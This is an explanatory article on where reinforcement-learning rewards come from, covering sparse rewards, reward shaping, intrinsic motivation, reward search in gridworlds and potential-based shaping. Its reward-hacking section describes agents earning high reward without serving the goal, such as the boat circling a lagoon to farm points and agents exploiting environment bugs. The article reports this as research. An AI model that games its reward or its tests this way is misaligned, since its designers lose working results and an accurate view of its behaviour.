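# Sources of reward signals in reinforcement learning: intrinsic motivation, reward shaping and rewards from language models

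## What a reward signal is and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers have used it to train systems that play Go, race simulated cars and steer robot arms, and more recently to train language models (programs that produce text) to solve mathematical problems. The program tries something, receives a number, and over many trials shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers, without being given a list of correct moves. Somebody therefore has to choose how to compute that number, and the choice determines what the program learns.

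In most research, a programmer supplies the reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives Cart Pole and Go as examples. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, people wrote the physics, decided that balancing the pole for longer is better, and coded a reward to match. Even in Go, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move, programmers had to pick a version of the rules under which a computer can score any finished game, because the rule sets in use disagree in rare cases. Mathewson worries that if every new task first needs a hand-written reward, reinforcement learning will not get far outside the environments that people have programmed themselves.

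### Agent, environment and return

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. For example, the agent might be a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a charging point on square 4. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which here is the number of its square. A state should contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next, so a fuller model would also include the battery level. The robot chooses an *action*, left or right, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number: 1 for arriving at the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for any other move. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. Tossing a coin at every square is a policy, but the best one here is always to go right.

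The reward calculation is by convention part of the environment, even if it runs on a robot's own computer, because the agent cannot change it at will. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues call whatever calculates the reward the "critic" and note that the theory and algorithms are the same wherever the reward comes from. A designer can therefore change the source of reward without changing the rest of the system.

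What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot goes straight from square 0 to the charger. It collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is

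$$G_0 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 0 + 0.729 \times 1 = 0.729.$$

A robot that arrives on its tenth move has a return of $0.9^9$, or about 0.387. Discounting thus favours early arrival without an explicit rule about speed; with $\gamma = 1$, both runs would score 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

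The *value function* gives the average return from each state if the agent starts there and follows its policy. For the robot that always goes right, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9, square 1 a value of 0.81 and square 0 a value of 0.729. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square. Many algorithms learn by estimating these values from experience. The estimates begin to rise only when the robot first reaches the charger. That arrival raises the estimate for square 3, then later runs raise the estimate for square 2, and so on down the corridor.

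### A correct reward that teaches nothing

A robot that moves at random in a corridor of five squares will soon reach the charger. The task is much harder in a large building where the robot can move in four directions and each run ends after 20 moves. If only one sequence of 20 moves leads to the charger, random choices will find it about once in 1.1 trillion runs. Although the reward specifies the task correctly, the robot learns nothing from it until then, because every run has the same return of 0. A reward like this, which is zero almost everywhere, is called *sparse*. A *dense* reward varies from step to step, so the agent has different results to compare early on.

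In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built a very simple version of the problem. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has to match a target row. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds, which is as uninformative as a constant 0. They argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail with more than 40 bits because the agent will never receive any other reward. In their experiment, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) solved the task only up to 13 bits. They thought that encouraging the agent to visit unfamiliar states would not help, because there are too many states.

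A reward based on the number of wrong bits solves the puzzle, because each correct flip immediately raises the reward. But someone has to know to count wrong bits. It is harder to know what to measure for a robot stacking bricks, and Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project whose reward needed five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms. A dense reward also isn't always better. In their tests with a simulated robot arm, the plain success-or-failure reward did better than the shaped versions once they added their technique, which replays a failed attempt as though its end point had been the goal.

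The same difficulty arises with language models. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and rewarded only correct paths. The model never produced one, so every reward was zero. The gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) was therefore also zero, and the model did not change. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three methods meant for hard problems, but none produced a correct path. One of the three credits each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance that the rest of the attempt succeeds, and this credit is also zero if no attempt ever succeeds.

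Mixing in easier networks, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the reward or the algorithm. The choice of easier problem mattered a lot. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and stop. When their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. The designer therefore didn't need a denser reward, but still needed some idea of which easy problems would help the model learn the hard one.

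### What the designer wants, measures and rewards

The reward that states the task often teaches too little, so designers commonly train on something else, and it becomes easy to confuse what they want with what they compute. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing and revising rewards, uses the example of a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a certain height for two seconds. To judge a trained robot, the designer runs ten tests and calculates its *fitness*, the fraction of tests with a proper two-second hold, so eight successes give a score of 0.8. During training, the robot learns from the *training reward*, which is a sum of separate rewards for reaching towards the cube, lifting it and keeping it up.

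The *task reward* is the reward that defines the task itself, in this case 1 for a complete hold and 0 otherwise. Training may use it as the whole reward, as one part of the reward, or not at all. A robot that reaches and lifts the cube but drops it every time can collect a good deal of training reward and still have a fitness of zero.

The word "fitness" comes from biology. Singh and colleagues compare an agent's fitness to an animal's reproductive success. In their account, the reward signals that shape the animal's behaviour come from things like food, which have tended to go along with that success. They also treat choosing a training reward as a search for the one that gives the agent the highest fitness, and the selected reward need not be the fitness score itself.

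A fitness measure can still leave out part of what the designer cares about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from a simulator of care robots. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the simulator's built-in reward, earning at least 75% of it, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

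### Three sources of reward

**Reward shaping** adds hints to the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as an extra signal that can speed up learning while, in the classical setting, the agent is still evaluated on the original objective. For the robot in the building, the designer might add 0.1 for every move that brings it closer to the charger. The designer must know the route, or at least what progress along it looks like, and partial knowledge can mislead the robot. If a wall stands in the way, a hint based on straight-line distance draws the robot into a dead end. Mathewson describes a milder case from Sony's work on the racing game Gran Turismo. The team rewarded progress around the track and found that an agent behind a fast opponent would follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision,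 so they had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

The term **intrinsic motivation** comes from psychology. Singh and colleagues trace it to a 1950 paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work on mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward for solving them. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the system computes from the agent's own experience or internal state, such as a bonus for every square the robot has not visited before. The designer doesn't need to know where the charger is, but specifies in general terms what is worth seeking, such as novelty, in the hope that an agent that seeks it will find something useful.

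These two sources may be indistinguishable in the arithmetic. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats both as "pseudo-rewards" added to the real one, and 0.1 for a nearer square enters the sum exactly as 0.1 for a new square does. Only the designer of the first reward had to know something about this building. It also matters whether the extra signal is added to the task reward or replaces it, which Bahrpeyma distinguishes as shaping and reward replacement. An agent that trains on novelty alone has no task reward to redirect it if seeking novelty doesn't help it complete the task.

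**Rewards from language models** start from a description in words, such as "drive to the charging point and keep out of people's way". The language model may turn the description into a program that computes the reward, often using the environment's source code. It may instead score the agent's behaviour or pick the better of two attempts. The designer doesn't have to define progress, because the model fills that in from its training. But the description has to cover what the designer cares about, and the model needs enough information about the agent's behaviour to judge it.

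### Reward hacking

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high training reward without serving the designer's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the usual example, in which researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

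There is a formal version of the idea, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) takes from Skalse and colleagues. Take the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy that stands in for it. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks the same one strictly lower. Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are such a pair. On this definition hackability is a property of the two rewards, and it holds whether or not any agent ever finds the bad policy. (Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one its training reward expressed.)

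Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward, as with the boat, from gaps in the environment, where the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a bug that lets it skip the challenge. Fixing a flawed reward means changing the scoring, while fixing a gap means repairing the environment, though they grant that the boundary is fuzzy. They also doubt that designers can avoid proxies altogether, because some goals, like a research breakthrough, are too rare to train on directly, and others, like a suitably polite tone of conversation, are too hard to define precisely.

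Rewards from very different sources can be compared by asking what the designer wrote down, what the designer had to know about useful behaviour to write it, what the agent then did, and how any error came to light. For the boat, the designers reused a score that the makers of the game had devised for human players. They had to know how points related to winning, and they were mistaken about that. The agent went round in circles. Its score was a fifth above the human average, which looked like success, so the error was clear only from watching the boat.

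## The Hungry–Thirsty gridworld: rewards that differ from the goal

The designers of the boat-racing agent accidentally gave it a reward that differed from their goal. A designer can also do this deliberately, by training an agent on a reward other than its fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested whether this helps, using a simulated world small enough for them to try thousands of rewards and measure the result of each.

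Walls with gaps in them divide a six-by-six grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These corners are random for each agent but stay fixed for its lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and relieves hunger for one time step. Drinking works only at the water and relieves thirst for ten steps on average, because thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

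The agent's fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to this score directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. An agent that stays at the food eventually becomes thirsty, and it then scores nothing until it has crossed the grid to drink and come back.

### A search over 3,240 rewards

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. The state was the agent's position and whether it was hungry or thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. Each function assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of the two. For each function, they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps in random layouts, under several learning and exploration rates, and recorded the average fitness at the best setting of those rates.

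| Agent's condition | Simple fitness reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The simple fitness reward did very poorly. A better version allowed any two values, one for being fed and one for everything else, so it could slightly penalize hunger. This probably helps because the agent's estimates start near zero. If every hungry step brings a small penalty, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries the others.

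Many of the 3,240 rewards beat even this version, and every one that did penalised thirst. In the best reward, a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Fitness peaked at this penalty, and only a narrow range around it beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent didn't eat often enough. With the best reward, the agent learned to walk back and forth between food and water.

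### The optimal reward problem

The search is an instance of what Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines as a general task for designers. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is to find

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $A(r)$ is the agent that learns from reward $r$. The history $h$ is everything that happens to this agent in that environment over its lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The procedure lets an agent learn from each candidate reward in environments sampled from $P$, averages the resulting fitness, and keeps the reward with the highest average.

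If the candidate rewards include fitness itself, an agent trained on the winning reward will have an expected fitness at least as high as one trained directly on fitness. This guarantee covers only the agent and the range of environments in the formula. The winning reward may rank outcomes differently than fitness does.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward separate from the designer's helps because real agents are limited. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, since it could maximise the designer's.

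One such limit is the agent's lifetime, which Sorg varied in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and strongly penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. The agent could have learned to fish in that time but would have had too few steps left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms. An agent trained on the designer's own values, even with the best constant added to them, gained from fishing only in lifetimes of about 40,000 steps or more.

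An agent can also be limited by how far ahead it can plan. Sorg and colleagues used a grid of three short corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. If the agent looks three moves ahead and the worm is six moves away, every plan has a value of zero and the agent moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state. Repeating an action immediately earns 0, while returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9. The bonus did not help an agent that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight moves ahead and so reach any worm. At planning depths in between, it helped considerably, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning.

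The bonus had an even larger effect on an agent that could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see the worm from a distance or remember which corridors it had already checked. Rewarded only for food, this agent ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, while moving at random would have produced about 700. Singh and colleagues explain that the agent got stuck because its model of the world predicted food wherever it had once found some. The best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and food only 0.147, and it raised the rate to about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. An agent that kept track of the places it had checked ate 115 per 1,000 steps.

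The agent's poor memory never improves, so it has to keep exploring for its whole life. An extra reward that speeds up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged would not be enough, because the best policy for this agent under the food reward gets stuck.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ by degree

The same kind of search selected both the thirst penalty, which looks like a shaping hint, and the bonus for neglected actions, which looks like intrinsic motivation. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They call a reward extrinsic if the behaviour it encourages leads fairly directly to fitness, as eating does, and intrinsic if the connection is more remote. Sex is more closely connected to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but they consider both to be only predictors of it.

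A grid with two boxes in its corners illustrates a remote connection between reward and fitness. A closed box contains food, which disappears unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

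This is a persuasive account of where rewards come from if something has selected them for fitness. The old distinction is still useful to someone writing a reward by hand, because the thirst penalty, unlike the bonus for neglected actions, requires knowledge of the particular world.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Designers rarely search so thoroughly. They work by trial and error, writing a reward, training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting. This is also the norm in research on self-driving cars. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of 24 practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers also watched experts do it in the Hungry–Thirsty gridworld.

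The 30 participants came from four US universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. In a one-hour session, each chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The goal was to maximize the number of steps in each 200-step run when the agent was not hungry. Participants each trained at least three agents and explained their reasoning as they worked, and the ten best results earned a small bonus. The first 12 participants used the original grid. After seeing them struggle, the researchers shrank it to a four-by-four grid for the other 18.

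Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it and measuring whether that policy kept the agent fed as often as the best policy under the plain task reward. This tests which behavior the reward favors, regardless of how well an algorithm learns from it. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 experts (53%) had written a reward that encoded the wrong task in at least some layouts.

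One participant's reward was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number seems reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. On the smaller grid, food can be nine steps from water. Suppose the agent reaches it before thirst returns (a chance of about 39%), eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty. It collects roughly

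$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking earns 0.3 per step. Most of the experts (83%) set their values by ranking how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time, which is what the agent maximises.

The second problem was overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm or setting and works badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per run on average during training, and the submitted one for about 0.2. The 68% is a generous count, since one algorithm was enough to qualify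 as overfitting. Still, nearly all the participants had complicated the reward unnecessarily, because every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward.

A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learning agent did with each, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so they were almost unrelated. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, regardless of thirst. This seems to conflict with the 2009 result, but the set-ups differed. In this experiment, the agent started afresh every 200 steps, and the coarser list of values did not allow a thirst penalty of exactly 0.04. The thirst penalty is best understood as a good match for one agent with one kind of lifetime,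 as one would expect from the optimal reward problem.

### Tasks that no such reward can express

This gridworld has a correct reward, which is 1 for every step without hunger. That reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and possibly the next state) and not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no correct Markov reward.

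Their proof includes an example with two states and two actions. This is like a robot that visits two rooms in turn, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each room. The acceptable policies are red then blue, and blue then red. If a Markov reward makes both of them optimal, then red and blue must be equally good in the first room, and equally good in the second. But then pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though it is not acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general principle that any policy mixing the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction" on a grid if any direction will do.

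A designer can often get round this. If one acceptable policy is enough, the designer can reward red in the first room and blue in the second. The designer can also add the last colour pressed to the state. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) generalise the second remedy. They show that if the designer's preferences between histories satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, each history can be given a number that measures how good it is, and the reward for a step can be the change in that number. In general, though, computing this reward requires remembering the whole history.

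Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them. They infer that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will face. The plain task reward in the gridworld avoids this problem because it defines the task in every layout, but many of the experts' rewards worked only where food and water were close together.

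### What the designer had to know

Singh and colleagues could search for a good reward without working out how much an agent should care about water, because a program could measure any agent's fitness by counting the steps it spent without hunger. A bad reward led to a low score, so nobody had to watch the agent to identify it. The researchers still had to choose what the reward could depend on, and a search over hunger alone would never have found the thirst penalty. Sorg and colleagues likewise included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help.

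They also needed enough computing power for the search. Running each of the 3,240 rewards for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, before averaging over layouts and settings. That is feasible in a tiny grid where the agent's knowledge fits in a table. When Booth and colleagues turned to agents with neural networks, each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train. Testing all 5,196 rewards ten times, one run after another, would have taken 108 to 397 days per algorithm. They instead tested 107 rewards, all written by the participants. In later work, language models propose the candidates.

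## A simulated bicycle: shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Many of the experts in the gridworld encoded the wrong task. A designer who starts with a correct task reward can make the same mistake by adding a hint to speed up learning, because the hint counts towards the return like any other reward. The best-known case is a simulated bicycle from 1998, which led a year later to a theorem about which hints leave the best policy unchanged.

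Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. An agent that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach the goal by chance, so rewarding it for heading in the right direction seems sensible. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the agent collected reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, quotes their comment that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

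The learning algorithm had worked correctly. As with the racing boat, the total reward would have looked like progress, but the bicycle's path showed the fault.

### The same mistake in a corridor

The robot in the corridor of five squares can make the same mistake. Suppose it starts on square 2 and the designer adds 0.5 for every step towards the charger, on top of the 1 for arriving. If the robot goes straight there, its return, with the same discount factor of 0.9, is

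$$0.5 + 0.9 \times (0.5 + 1) = 1.85.$$

If it shuttles between squares 2 and 3 forever, it collects 0.5 on every second step:

$$0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.5 + 0.81^2 \times 0.5 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.63.$$

The best policy under this reward never reaches the charger.

Raising the reward at the charger above about 1.87 would solve the problem here, but without discounting, no fixed reward is large enough. In Klassen's version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a net reward of 1, so an agent that repeats them enough times can collect more than any fixed reward at the goal.

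The designer could instead subtract 0.5 for every step back. This removes most of the gain from moving back and forth, but the penalty always comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round trip still yields a net reward of $0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. To remove the gain entirely, the shaping reward has to take the discount factor into account.

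### Potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that does this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ (phi), the *potential*, to each state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra term if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential that is a function of the state, even a badly chosen one.

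The proof is to add up the extra rewards over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, discounting each as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, with the same power of $\gamma$ both times, so the intermediate terms cancel in a telescoping sum. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, and the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the shaping reward preserves the ranking of all policies, including the nearly optimal ones that agents tend to learn in practice.

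The name comes from physics. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare the potential to potential energy, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

In the corridor, let the potential be half the number of the square, and 0 at the charger. Square 2 then has a potential of 1 and square 3 a potential of 1.5. A step from 2 to 3 earns $0.9 \times 1.5 - 1 = 0.35$, and a step back earns $0.9 \times 1 - 1.5 = -0.6$. The step from 3 to the charger earns the task reward of 1 and loses the 1.5 that the robot was holding, a total of −0.5. Going to the charger is therefore worth

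$$0.35 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.10,$$

while shuttling is worth

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.9 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.81} = -1.00.$$

| Policy from square 2 | Task reward only | With bonus of 0.5 | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 0.90 | 1.85 | −0.10 |
| Shuttle between 2 and 3 | 0.00 | 2.63 | −1.00 |
| Advantage of going to the charger | 0.90 | −0.78 | 0.90 |

Shaping lowers both returns by exactly 1, the potential of the starting square. A single step can still earn a positive shaping reward, as the step from 2 to 3 does. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes overstate the result by claiming that a loop generates no shaping reward at all, when the theorem shows only that looping can't improve a policy's standing relative to other policies.

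### The end of a run

The proof doesn't fully cover tasks that end. If a run ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it may depend on what the agent did. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run can end, as in the corridor, so that the final shaping reward cancels the agent's remaining potential. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can settle on a different solution if the designer doesn't do this.

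Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a time limit also counts as an end. Suppose each run in the corridor stops after three moves, which leaves a shuttling robot on square 3. If that square keeps its potential when time runs out, the robot's return is $0.729 \times 1.5 - 1 \approx 0.09$. This beats the −0.10 for reaching the charger, so the otherwise harmless hint again makes shuttling the better choice. If the potential drops to zero when time runs out, the return for shuttling is −1.00, as before. This rule is easy to forget when a program learns the potential from data, because the learning process does not set it to zero at the end of a run.

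### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment or the task.

Other hints can be harmless too. In the corridor, a plain bonus of 0.2 per forward step is safe, since going to the charger is then worth 1.28 and shuttling only 1.05. But if the reward at the charger were 0.5 instead of 1, going there would be worth 0.83, and the robot would do better to shuttle. The designer therefore has to check a plain bonus against the rest of the reward, and check it again whenever something changes, which isn't necessary with a potential.

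The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible, but in practice designers nearly always know something. Someone training a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are or how often the wheels slip, but does know that the robot can't jump across the building. Jenner and colleagues proved that, even with such partial knowledge, potentials are the only additions that are sure to preserve the best policies. Their result requires that, wherever two different states could come next, the environment might let the agent choose between them. A designer who knows the environment fully can find other additions that are safe, but may not need a learning agent.

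### Estimating the distance to the goal

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the best policy's value function. In the corridor, that function rises from 0.729 on square 0 to 1 on square 3. With these values as potentials, every step towards the charger earns 0 and every step away earns less than 0. For example, the step from 3 back to 2 earns $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$. The robot can then recognise a good move from the immediate reward, without working out its later consequences.

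Anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so the 1999 experiments tested whether rough estimates are good enough. In the first set, which Klassen describes, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of −1 for every step, with no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Since an attempted step towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares, the researchers estimated the number of steps left by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8, and used minus this number as the potential. On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential would be −22.5. They also tried a potential half as large.

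In the second set, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it had. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is a guess at how many steps the task takes. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. If $t$ is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −20 after two flags. This potential ignores where the agent is standing. The researchers compared it with a more finely tuned estimate and with no shaping. They report in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potentials based on distance and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

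### A hint is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simple explanation of what a potential does to a learning agent. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received. These estimates need starting values, usually zero.

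Wiewiora compared two learners. The first starts with some table of estimates and receives the shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with the same table, with $\Phi(s)$ added to every estimate for state $s$. Suppose the first learner's estimates are all zero when the robot takes its first step, from square 2 to square 3. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.35, so its error is 0.35. The second receives nothing, but its estimates start at 1 for square 2 and 1.5 for square 3, so its error is also $0.9 \times 1.5 - 1 = 0.35$. The errors are always equal because both contain $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which comes from the reward for the first learner and from the starting estimates for the second. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step and continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$.

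That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a rule that chooses by comparing the actions, such as taking the best one or taking the best one with occasional random moves. Given the same experiences, the two learners choose their next action with identical probabilities. For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises entering the potential as the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful in environments with continuous states, where the agent may have no such table.

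The equivalence helps explain why a potential is safe, since Q-learning corrects its starting values as it gathers experience. It also means a bad potential has the same drawbacks as bad starting values. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent follows each disappointing action with one it has not tried.

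### A safe hint can slow learning

By the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but an agent may still take a very long time to find them. Müller and Kudenko worked out which potentials help from the first steps. If all value estimates start at $Q_0$, an action's estimate rises after the first try only if its reward, including the shaping reward, is more than $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. With starting values of zero, good moves should therefore earn a positive total reward and bad moves a negative one.

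The corridor example fails this test, although it satisfies the theorem. The robot's first step into the charger earns −0.5. Its estimate for that step falls below zero, while the estimate for turning back, which it hasn't tried, is still zero. On its next visit to square 3 the robot therefore prefers to turn back. It will eventually learn that turning back is worse (the correct shaped values are −0.5 and −0.69), but at first the hint steers it away from the goal. To prevent this, every potential has to lie between two limits:

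$$r_\infty - (1-\gamma)Q_0 \;<\; \Phi(s) \;<\; r_g - (1-\gamma)Q_0,$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for reaching the goal and $r_\infty$ the reward for any other step. With $Q_0 = 0$, the potential next to the charger has to be less than 1. If the designer uses a quarter of the square number instead of half, the last step earns 0.25 and the step from 2 to 3 earns 0.175, so both now look attractive.

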